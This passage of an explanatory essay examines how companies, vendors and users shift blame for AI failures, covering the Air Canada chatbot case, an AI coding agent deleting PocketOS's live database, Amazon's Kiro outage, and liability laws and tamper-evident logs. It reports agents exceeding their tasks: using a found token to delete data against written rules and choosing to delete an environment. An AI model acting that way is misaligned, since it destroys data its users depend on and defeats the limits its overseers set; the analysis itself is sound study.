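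Townsend also assumed that a check reveals the truth to the other side without error, and left independent auditors out of the model. When a company reads its own log, nobody else learns what the log contains until the company releases it. In the San Jose case, the insurer could rely on the truck's dashcam because neither the insurer nor the man claiming the money owned it. If the insurer had owned the only camera and could have decided whether anyone else saw the footage, an honest driver would have had good reason to worry.

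## Organisations that blame an AI agent, and vendors that blame the customer

AI agents can change code, send emails and delete files on a person's instructions. If one causes damage, the company using it can blame the software, and the vendor can blame how the customer set it up. Both may be partly right. Outsiders usually hear these explanations long before they can check them, because the companies hold nearly all the records.

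### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the refund. The chatbot had linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

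Air Canada's explanation changed during the dispute, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Before the tribunal, the airline blamed the customer, arguing that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. It also argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers.

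The tribunal member interpreted Air Canada's argument as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline never explained its reasoning. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the airline could hardly dispute it. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and didn't supply the contract terms it was relying on. It also produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal assumed that this evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure, much as the buyer in Milgrom's model assumes the worst about anything a salesman withholds.

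Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Apart from the interest, fighting the claim cost it only C$125 more than paying at the start. If staff time and bad publicity are also ignored, a company that refused every claim like this would save money unless at least about 84% of customers pursued them to the end. The decision contains no evidence that Air Canada made this calculation. An employee represented the airline, and the argument about the chatbot may just have been a badly prepared defence.

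### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In late April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

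The volume held the live data and the recent backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted everything with a single command to Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers, in both the agent and Railway's infrastructure.

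The agent's action was only one of several things that had to go wrong:

| What went wrong | Who had most control over it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Anthropic and the maker of Cursor |
| A working token was in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS |
| The token, created for managing web domains, could also delete live data | Railway, and PocketOS, which hadn't realised this |
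| The deletion went through without any request for confirmation | Railway |
| The recent backups were in the same volume as the data | Railway, and PocketOS, which relied on them |
| PocketOS's newest separate backup was three months old | PocketOS |

If any one of the first three had been absent, the agent could not have deleted the data as it did. A confirmation step might also have stopped it, unless the agent could have confirmed its own command. Better backups would have made the loss much smaller. Brinsa points out that the agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules but stayed within the access it had. "The agent ignored its rules" and "the customer left a powerful token where the agent could find it" are therefore both accurate, but they support blaming different companies.

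Crane's account helped PocketOS by directing attention to its suppliers when its customers had lost their bookings. But he also disclosed facts that reflected badly on his company, including the token, and someone trying only to shift blame would probably have left those facts out.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the public discussion and helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The data came from Railway's off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The loss was smaller than Crane's first post suggested, though he may well have believed the data were gone. Restoring the data did not settle whose fault the deletion was.

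### What an agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes one line from it: "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. A language model answers a question about its actions the same way it writes anything else, by generating text that fits what came before. Here that included Crane's question and probably also the safety rules and a list of the agent's recent commands. From that material, a model can correctly work out which rules it broke. It can also generate a plausible motive, whether or not that motive had anything to do with the command. The explanation may be right, but an investigator would have to confirm it in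 some other way. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, The Verge advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

People usually trust a confession because confessing can harm the person who does it. When George McGee told the emergency operator after the Key Largo crash that he hadn't been looking, he exposed himself to a lawsuit and possibly to criminal charges. An agent has no money, licence or freedom to lose, so its confession lacks that credibility. Its answer also depends on how the question is worded, and a user who asks "Which rules did you break?" is likely to get a list of broken rules. An investigator could ask in several neutral and leading ways and see whether the answer changes. The command that Railway received, with its time and token, is much better evidence of what happened than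 the agent's confession.

Even so, a confession could do a lot to persuade the public. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed a user far less when the AI had chosen the harmful act by itself, and the PocketOS agent's text describes exactly that. A company could exploit this by prompting its agent until it produced a suitable apology, though there is no sign that Crane did so.

### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

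Amazon blamed its engineers' use of its coding agent, Kiro, for a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used in Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, in mid-December 2025. Amazon sells Kiro and also uses it to work on AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption happened after engineers had let Kiro make certain changes (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said the agent had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

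An AWS spokesperson gave CRN a different cause, "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", quoted in *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

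The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, but calls this a coincidence. Hart, in *Amazon's AI coding assistant Kiro caused 13-hour AWS outage in China*, reports that Kiro normally needs human approval for changes but had its operator's permissions, and that human error contributed. The remaining dispute is whether the agent's choice was also a cause.

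Amazon's argument shows that the access controls were dangerous whoever was using them, but not that the agent made no difference. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error but, in this case, didn't. A fair test would be to ask how many engineers with the same task and permissions would have deleted the environment. If most would have, Amazon is right to focus on the access controls. If hardly any would have, the agent's choice was also an important cause, even though better controls would have prevented the deletion.

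Even if the engineers made a mistake, the company may have made it more likely. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had pushed its staff to use Kiro rather than competing tools. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon staff using Kiro did not always have a colleague review the code it wrote. An engineer who skips a check the company doesn't require is in a similar position to a safety driver whose employer supervises her poorly.

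Amazon stood to gain from calling the outage user error, because that protects the reputation of a product it sells. The users were its own employees, so it could not blame an outside customer. Amazon's explanation may be correct, but outsiders can't easily check it. Amazon never published its internal report on the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the Financial Times' sources are anonymous. TechRadar also reports that Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards", which would make sense whether the main problem was the agent or its permissions.

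### The outages of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, in response to three large outages in five days, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin got the idea from a contact in the technology industry whom he wouldn't name. The contact's theory was that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

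None of the three organisations blamed AI in its public explanation.

| Outage | The organisation's explanation | What others said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and Teams, 12 November | An undetected bug from July, more traffic and less server capacity; not AI agents | Mullin's contact suspected it |
| Flights grounded by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 13 November | A flood of data that destabilised old equipment; root cause still under investigation | Mullin's contact suspected it |
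| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | A senator's office linked the bank outages to faulty patches for flaws that AI had found |

The evidence for a link to AI is strongest for the bank outages. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team said that badly installed patches were linked to those outages and to another at the National Security Agency. AI models now find security flaws faster than technical teams can safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the same flaws.

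An AI tool found a flaw, and a person then approved and installed a repair that broke something else, which is very different from an AI taking down a bank. The discovery was a cause because the bank would not have installed the patch without it. But an inspector who finds a crack in a bridge is not to blame if the builders botch the repair. The tool might still share the blame if it exaggerated the danger or recommended a fix without warning what else the fix would affect. Forlini notes that nobody outside the bank yet knows what information the staff got from the tool.

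"A software bug", "a botched patch" and "a patch for a flaw that AI found" could all describe the same morning outage at Chase. An FBI official traced the outage to software that the bank had released earlier that day. "Botched patch" draws attention to how well the bank tested its software, while the reference to AI suggests that outside pressure forced the bank to hurry. Forlini cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives gave Congress the explanation involving AI, which helps them but may also be true.

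Mullin had no obvious reason to protect Chase, and repeating a contact's theory on television looks more like an honest misattribution than a strategy. The AI critic Gary Marcus shared the contact's suspicion and told Lichtenberg he doubted the companies were being fully candid, but he offered this as an intuition. He suggested that outside researchers might find evidence in public logs.

### The FTC chairman's hammer

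Seven weeks before Mullin's interview, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had rejected this way of talking about AI. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes him as saying he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, but in many cases the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He added that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

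If Ferguson is right about the logs, they are strong evidence that some companies falsely blamed software that was following instructions. But he doesn't identify a particular log in the quoted remarks. He says that examining the audit trails "reveals, we'll know," that the agents were following instructions, which could describe evidence he had seen or evidence he expected. Five days later, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

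The hammer comparison works for someone who tells an agent to hack a website. It fits PocketOS badly, because nobody there asked for a deletion and, unlike a hammer, the agent looked for another tool when the first one failed. Ferguson's view is still a useful answer to a company that says its agent went rogue, because people chose the agent, gave it access and decided whether it needed approval.

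The hammer comparison doesn't say which of those people should answer for the harm. A vendor could use it to blame the customer who held the hammer, and may escape blame for making it. Ferguson's earlier views point partly in that direction. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC action against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He argued that the agency was overreaching by penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. Townhall, however, understood his Austin remarks to cover the people who design and deploy agents as well as those who instruct them.

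Companies may also have a legal reason to say that an agent acted alone. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that US hacking laws don't extend easily to agents, partly because the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If nobody intended the hacking, that offence is harder to prove. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts warn US law may not cover rogue agents.

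### Why agents are harder to judge than cars

After a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance, investigators can check whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. They have no equivalent measurement for an agent given a broad goal. "Fix the login problem" neither requires deleting a database nor clearly rules it out, so even the exact instruction may not settle whether the user was responsible. Investigators also need to know what the agent could do, who gave it that access and whether anyone had to approve its actions.

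Different companies often control what an AI agent can access and whether it needs confirmation before acting. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software company has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent then emails private information to someone. The employee can truthfully say that he asked only for a draft, the employer that it didn't choose the setting, and the software company that it didn't connect the records.

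A carmaker like Tesla builds the car, writes the driving software and holds most of the data. In the PocketOS case, however, one company made the model, another made the coding tool, a third provided the cloud hosting and a fourth owned the database, and probably none of them had the whole record. Each could release accurate evidence about its own part that made the others look responsible.

The incentive to take care weakens further when more parties share the loss. If four companies split each loss equally, the $3,000 precaution from the earlier crash example would save the company that took it only $1,250, half as much as with two parties. The easiest precaution at PocketOS might have been to remove one token from one file, which would probably have been worthwhile even for a quarter of the benefit. But PocketOS didn't know what the token could do, and although Railway did, it may not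 have known where PocketOS had left the token.

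## Legal rules that change who gains from false blame

Lawmakers can make false blame less profitable without working out who is lying. In the earlier model of a driver at fault, a law can raise f, the amount someone still owes after a successful lie, lower a, the chance that a court believes an unchecked account, or raise q, the chance that someone checks it. Most of the laws below do at least one of these, and most also make some other false account more valuable.

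### California bars the excuse that the AI acted alone

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the change, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316), on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

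The barred excuse probably did not help defendants much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, cites no defendant who had won with the excuse. The only attempt it cites is the Air Canada chatbot case, which the airline lost.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators then amended the bill, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. A defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim.

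The driver in the invented cyclist crash "used" the software, so under California's AB 316 he couldn't argue in his defence that the car acted alone. He could still argue that the carmaker had designed the software badly and ask the jury to assign the carmaker most of the fault, and the carmaker could reply that he had overridden the software. AB 316 wouldn't have affected Tesla's defence in the Key Largo case either, because Tesla blamed a person.

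Companies that can't blame the AI have more reason to blame the user or the victim. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, many mock jurors who learned that an AI can't bear fault moved some of its share of the fault to the user or the victim. AB 316 doesn't direct real jurors to assign that share to the deployer.

### Treating the AI's fault like an employee's

Vicarious liability would change who gains from false blame. It makes one party pay for another's wrongful acts, and the usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, so the victim could collect the whole award from the employer.

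If courts treated AI systems the same way, a deployer would gain nothing by describing its chatbot as an independent agent. In the earlier example of the leaked novel, the deployer would owe 55% no matter how independent the jurors thought the AI was. Nguyen and colleagues add that such a rule would stop companies from replacing staff with AI to avoid liability for their mistakes.

Applying this rule to AI is still mostly a proposal. An employer is liable for an employee's fault, but an AI system cannot legally be at fault, so courts would first have to decide what counts as careless behaviour by a chatbot. They would also have to decide who counts as its employer. At PocketOS, the agent was working on the customer's instructions, but other companies had built and supplied it.

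Employers are also generally liable only for what employees do as part of their jobs. Under the same rule, a deployer would have a new reason to claim that its agent had gone far beyond its task or that the user had tricked it. Courts often hold employers liable even when an employee broke the employer's rules while doing the job, so a deployer might not gain much by claiming that the agent ignored its instructions.

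### Britain shields the person in a self-driving car

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who is legally responsible for the driving. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but isn't doing so while its self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives, such as when it runs a red light, but can still commit offences that concern their own condition, such as being drunk.

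The car can issue a "transition demand", a request for the user-in-charge to take over, which starts a transition period. Suppose this period lasts ten seconds (an invented figure) and the car runs a red light.

| When the car runs the light | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
|---|---|
| Before any demand | Yes |
| 8 seconds after the demand, before the user takes control | Yes |
| Just after the user takes control, because of something the car did earlier | Yes, if the user then drove as a careful and competent driver would |
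| 12 seconds after the demand | No, unless the car had breached certain conditions of its authorisation |

These rules protect drivers from last-second handovers. In the Key Largo crash, Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before impact. If a car covered by the British Act demanded a handover that late, the person inside would keep their immunity, so the developer couldn't shift criminal responsibility to them by having the car give up control just before a crash. The rule in the third row matters too, because people who lost their immunity as soon as they touched the wheel would have a reason not to intervene.

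A sharp boundary gives people a reason to lie about exactly when the handover happened. If a jury divides fault by percentage, a driver who slightly misstates the facts may save a few thousand dollars. Under the British Act, a difference of four seconds can determine whether he has committed an offence at all. He could claim that the demand to take over came later than it did, that he never received one, or that he hadn't yet taken control. The developer has the opposite incentive because it may lose its authorisation.

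Parliament partly offset this by requiring anyone who claims immunity to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period hadn't ended. Suppose a conviction costs a driver the equivalent of $100,000 and the penalty for an exposed lie is $40,000. Since immunity reduces f to zero, a driver whose unchecked story has a 50% chance of success gains by lying unless someone checks at least 56% of such stories. If the burden of proof cuts that chance to 10%, checking 20% of them is enough, but a truthful driver whose car lost its log would then also have only a 10% chance of success.

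The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving vehicle's insurer pays the people the vehicle injures and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist in Britain wouldn't have to wait while the driver and the carmaker argued about the handover of control.

Nobody can use the immunity yet. The British government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* is due to put the Act into effect in 2027, and CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation, including the system for authorising vehicles, in the second half of that year. The rules on permits for self-driving passenger services came into force earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*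 (2026).

From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to British users may not call a vehicle "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. A separate offence covers other wording that misleads people in the same way. The restrictions should reduce honest mistakes about who is to blame, since fewer drivers of Level 2 cars will have heard that their car drives itself. They also make it harder for a company to advertise that its software does the driving and then blame the driver in court.

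### Colorado divides fault between developers and deployers

Colorado's new *Senate Bill 26-189* deals with discrimination by automated tools that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Courts hearing claims under the state's discrimination laws must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault". The law creates no new joint and several liability. Using an automated tool is also no defence, even for a manager who lets software choose whom to dismiss.

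A developer owes money only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This gives developers a reason to write narrow instructions and then say the deployer ignored them. The word "or" limits that tactic, because a developer that advertised a use would seem to remain liable even if its manual warned against that use. Both sides would argue about documents that predate the harm, which are easier to check than anyone's memory of it.

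The law also cancels most contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Suppose a bank's loan-scoring tool causes a $100,000 loss, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the bank 40%. If the contract made the bank cover the developer's liability, the bank would pay the full $100,000 and the developer would have little financial reason to fix the tool. Without that term, the developer pays $60,000. But each percentage point of fault now shifts $1,000 from one company to the other, so they have more reason to blame each other. Both companies may still buy insurance against such claims.

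People affected by an adverse decision can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, access to the evidence and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply default to the tool's output. An employee who clicks "approve" without any of these wouldn't meet the definition of a human reviewer and would be easy to blame, much like the human in Elish's moral crumple zone.

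The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said the state's draft rules still had the January date in October and asked for at least another twelve months.

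### Pooling liability between careless deployers and users

For careless use of generative AI, Nguyen and colleagues propose the opposite of Colorado's approach. If two or more parties deployed or used it without reasonable care and together caused an indivisible harm, the victim could collect the whole award from any of them. They point out that Nevada and Oregon normally divide liability in negligence cases but make an exception for some pollution cases, such as toxic spills.

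The case of the leaked novel shows how this changes the deployer's incentives. Suppose the author has lost $100,000 and the editor who uploaded the novel has no money, so the author receives only what the deployer pays. Jurors first assign 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, and then have to reassign the AI's share.

| Who takes the AI's 15% | Deployer pays, divided liability | Deployer pays, pooled liability |
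|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Editor | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Author | $40,000 | $75,000 |

Under divided liability, the deployer saves $15,000 by persuading the jury to blame either the editor or the author. Under pooled liability, it still saves $15,000 by blaming the author but saves nothing by blaming the editor, who has no money. The proposal therefore protects victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but it also gives deployers more reason to focus blame on the victim. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as happened in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If the editor did have money, the deployer could usually recover the editor's share later, so blaming the editor would again save it money.

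Under pooled liability, a deployer also gains a lot by escaping fault completely. If the jury finds the author 10% at fault, the deployer 1% and the editor 89%, the deployer pays $90,000. If it finds the deployer blameless, the deployer pays nothing. Under divided liability, the deployer would pay only $1,000 for its 1% share. Pooled liability would therefore give a deployer a strong reason to exaggerate how carefully it had tested its system. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the rule could be expensive for small AI companies and slow innovation.

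### Europe makes it costly to withhold evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, so courts will apply both for years.

The directive changes what a carmaker gains by blaming the driver. Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a defective car and a careless driver injure a cyclist, the manufacturer owes her full compensation, less any reduction for her own fault. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the jury found McGee 67% at fault, which cut Tesla's share of the compensation from about $129 million to $43 million. A European manufacturer may still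 try to recover money from the driver afterwards. It also has a strong reason to deny any defect, because the driver's carelessness would then be the only explanation.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as logs, with protection for trade secrets. Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

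A company can rebut these presumptions, but a company hiding an unfavourable log would struggle to do so without producing it. In the earlier model of a silent carmaker, silence often worked because the court couldn't tell whether the company had no log or was hiding a damaging one. The directive puts a silent company at a disadvantage when the claimant can show that a log exists. It helps less if the company never recorded the data, so by itself it might encourage companies to record less. Separate logging duties in the EU's AI Act weaken that incentive for some systems.

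Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help someone who has an AI system's complete log but can't explain why the system acted as it did.

The disclosure rule also applies to claimants. A driver who sues a manufacturer over sudden acceleration may have to hand over any footage from his pedal camera. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A European company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

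The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on carelessness easier to win, including those against deployers and professional users. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

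The withdrawal leaves victims with much stronger tools against manufacturers than against careless operators. If a hospital misuses a sound diagnostic system, an injured patient has to rely on national law, because the hospital isn't normally the system's manufacturer. Patients therefore have a reason to describe the hospital's mistake as a defect in the software, and the hospital has little reason to correct them.

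### When the data have disappeared

An adverse inference is an assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have produced it. The tribunal in the Air Canada case drew one when the airline supplied no evidence about its reduced fare.

American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. If the party was careless, the judge can order milder measures to repair the harm. Judge Bloom applied a similar distinction in the Key Largo case, where she found negligence but no intent and ordered Tesla only to pay costs.

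Requiring proof of intent protects companies that lose data by accident, but it can also leave deliberate deletion profitable. Suppose a carmaker has a log showing that its software was entirely to blame. Producing the log would cost it $100,000, while without the log a jury would make it pay only $20,000. If courts find deliberate deletion in one such case in four, and then treat the carmaker as fully to blame, deleting the log costs $40,000 on average, $60,000 less than producing it.

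An automatic inference would remove this gain, because the carmaker would pay $100,000 either way. But it would also punish a company whose log was harmless and disappeared by accident. After the Spring crash, for example, a court would have had to count the data lost in the fire against Tesla, although the owner had been driving. Courts could avoid much of this problem by limiting the inference to data that a company had a duty to keep and could reasonably have preserved, such as a copy on its own servers.

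### Careless users and weak claims

A common objection to strict liability is that users will take less care if the developer pays for accidents. The $3,000 precaution in the earlier example is worthwhile for the driver only if a crash would cost him at least $60,000. Suppose his share of a loss is $80,000, but the manufacturer pays the victim and recovers that share from him only half the time. He then expects to pay $40,000 per crash and skips the precaution.

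The European directive isn't meant to protect careless drivers. They remain liable under national law, and if they are injured, their own carelessness can reduce their compensation. But manufacturers may find it too expensive or embarrassing to sue their customers, which would let careless drivers avoid paying. Di and colleagues' simulation of fully automated cars suggests that less careful drivers need not mean more crashes overall, but carelessness is a greater concern in Level 2 cars, whose safety depends on the driver's attention.

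Presumptions could also attract weak or dishonest claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 crashes, only 18% of the claims against the machine were true. If courts presumed a defect whenever somebody complained, the other 82% would also succeed. The European directive requires more than a complaint, and a manufacturer can produce the machine's log in its defence if the log is favourable. Most of the Korean drivers who claimed sudden acceleration would probably have lost once the manufacturer did so, because their cars' recorders showed pressure on the accelerator.

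Some false claims could still succeed because defending against them is expensive. A manufacturer that would have to spend $15,000 to retrieve a log and explain it in court may prefer to pay a claimant $10,000, even when the log would disprove the claim. Paying everyone who asks would attract more claims, so a manufacturer that expects many of them has a reason to fight some even when settling would cost less. Courts in most European countries also make the losing side pay much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages people from suing when they know the log will disprove their claim.

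## Records and system designs that make false blame harder

Several of these legal rules work only if somebody has kept a log. A European court can't make a company hand over data that nobody recorded, and a British driver will struggle to prove when his car asked him to take over if the car didn't store the time. To settle an argument about who was in control, a control record has to answer four questions:

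- Who or what was acting at each moment?
- What information did the person and the system each have?
- Who could have stepped in?
- Did they have enough time?

A record that answers only the first question can mislead, as the pedal data alone would have done in the Key Largo case.

### A handover, second by second

In this invented example, a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h and approaches roadworks that its software can't handle.

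| Seconds before impact | Entry | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The system asks the driver to take over because of roadworks | The system was driving and had recognised that it needed help | That the driver noticed |
| 6 | The system repeats the request and vibrates the seat | The system issued a stronger warning | That the driver understood what was ahead |
| 4 | The driver turns the wheel and the system switches off | The driver was in control from then on | That he was ready to drive |
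| 2.5 | The driver brakes | He had reacted to something | That he couldn't have braked earlier |
| 0 | The car hits a parked works van and the airbag fires | When the impact happened | Whose fault it was |

Speed data let an investigator check whether the driver had time to stop. If the brakes slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, the van was about 89 metres away when he took over. A driver who began braking one second after taking over would have stopped in about 83 metres. So he could have avoided the crash, but only by braking within about 1.2 seconds of taking over. The carmaker will say that he had ten seconds' warning, and he will say that nobody could assess the roadworks that quickly. Whether the system should have asked him to take over sooner depends on when it first detected the roadworks, which this log doesn't include.

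### An AI agent, second by second

In a second invented example, an employee asks an AI agent to clear out some old files, and it deletes customer contracts.

| Seconds | Entry | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The employee types "Delete last year's test files" | What he asked for | What he knew about the folders |
| 0.5 | The agent uses a permission from the IT department to delete anything on the shared drive | The employer gave the agent more access than this task needed | That anyone had considered the risk |
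| 5.8 | The agent prepares a command to delete a folder called "archive" | The agent chose the folder | Why it chose that one |
| 6.0 | A window asks "Delete 1 folder?" | What the employee could see | That he read it |
| 7.1 | Someone using the employee's account clicks "yes" | The account approved the command after 1.1 seconds | That he had assessed it |
| 9.6 | The storage service reports deleting 41,200 files | The command caused the loss | Who should pay for it |

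The employer could point to the click and say that the employee approved the deletion. That argument is much less convincing because the window mentioned neither the 41,200 files nor the contracts, and nobody could open the folder and look inside in 1.1 seconds. A log that stored only commands and results would leave out the employee's best evidence.

### Making a log hard to alter

Different devices usually produce different parts of a record, so their clocks have to agree. If the storage service's clock in the example ran three seconds slow, its log would show the deletion at 6.6 seconds, before anyone had approved it, and the agent would seem to have acted without permission.

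The record also has to keep human and system inputs separate. In a car, that means storing the positions of both the accelerator pedal and the throttle. In an office, it means giving the agent its own account, because if it logs in as the employee, nobody can tell afterwards which of them issued a command.

Each entry should identify the software version. Companies can update cars and AI models overnight, so an investigator who tests the new version may not be able to reproduce what the old one did.

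A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing even one character changes the code, and in practice nobody can write a different text that produces the same one. Each new entry in the log includes the code of the entry before it. Suppose the second entry's code is 9B2 (real codes are much longer), so the third entry contains "9B2". If someone later edits the second entry, its code changes to E55, which no longer matches the 9B2 in the third entry.

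A company that holds the whole chain could still edit an entry and recalculate every code after it. To make such edits detectable, it can send the newest code to an outsider, such as its insurer, every few minutes. The insurer learns nothing about the log's contents but can later check whether the log still produces the same code. The codes can't restore a deleted log, so a full copy outside the company's control is safer. The company can encrypt that copy and leave the key with a third party.

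Digital signatures do a similar job for approvals. The employee's device uses a secret key to sign the exact text he approved, so neither he nor his employer can later substitute a different text. The signature shows that someone used his key, but not that he understood the request. It shows very little if the agent could also use the key.

Finally, the log has to last long enough. The Key Largo plaintiffs began asking Tesla for its crash data about four years after the crash. Keeping everything for that long is expensive, so a sensible compromise is to delete routine entries after some months but preserve the relevant ones as soon as an accident or complaint occurs.

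### What cars have to record

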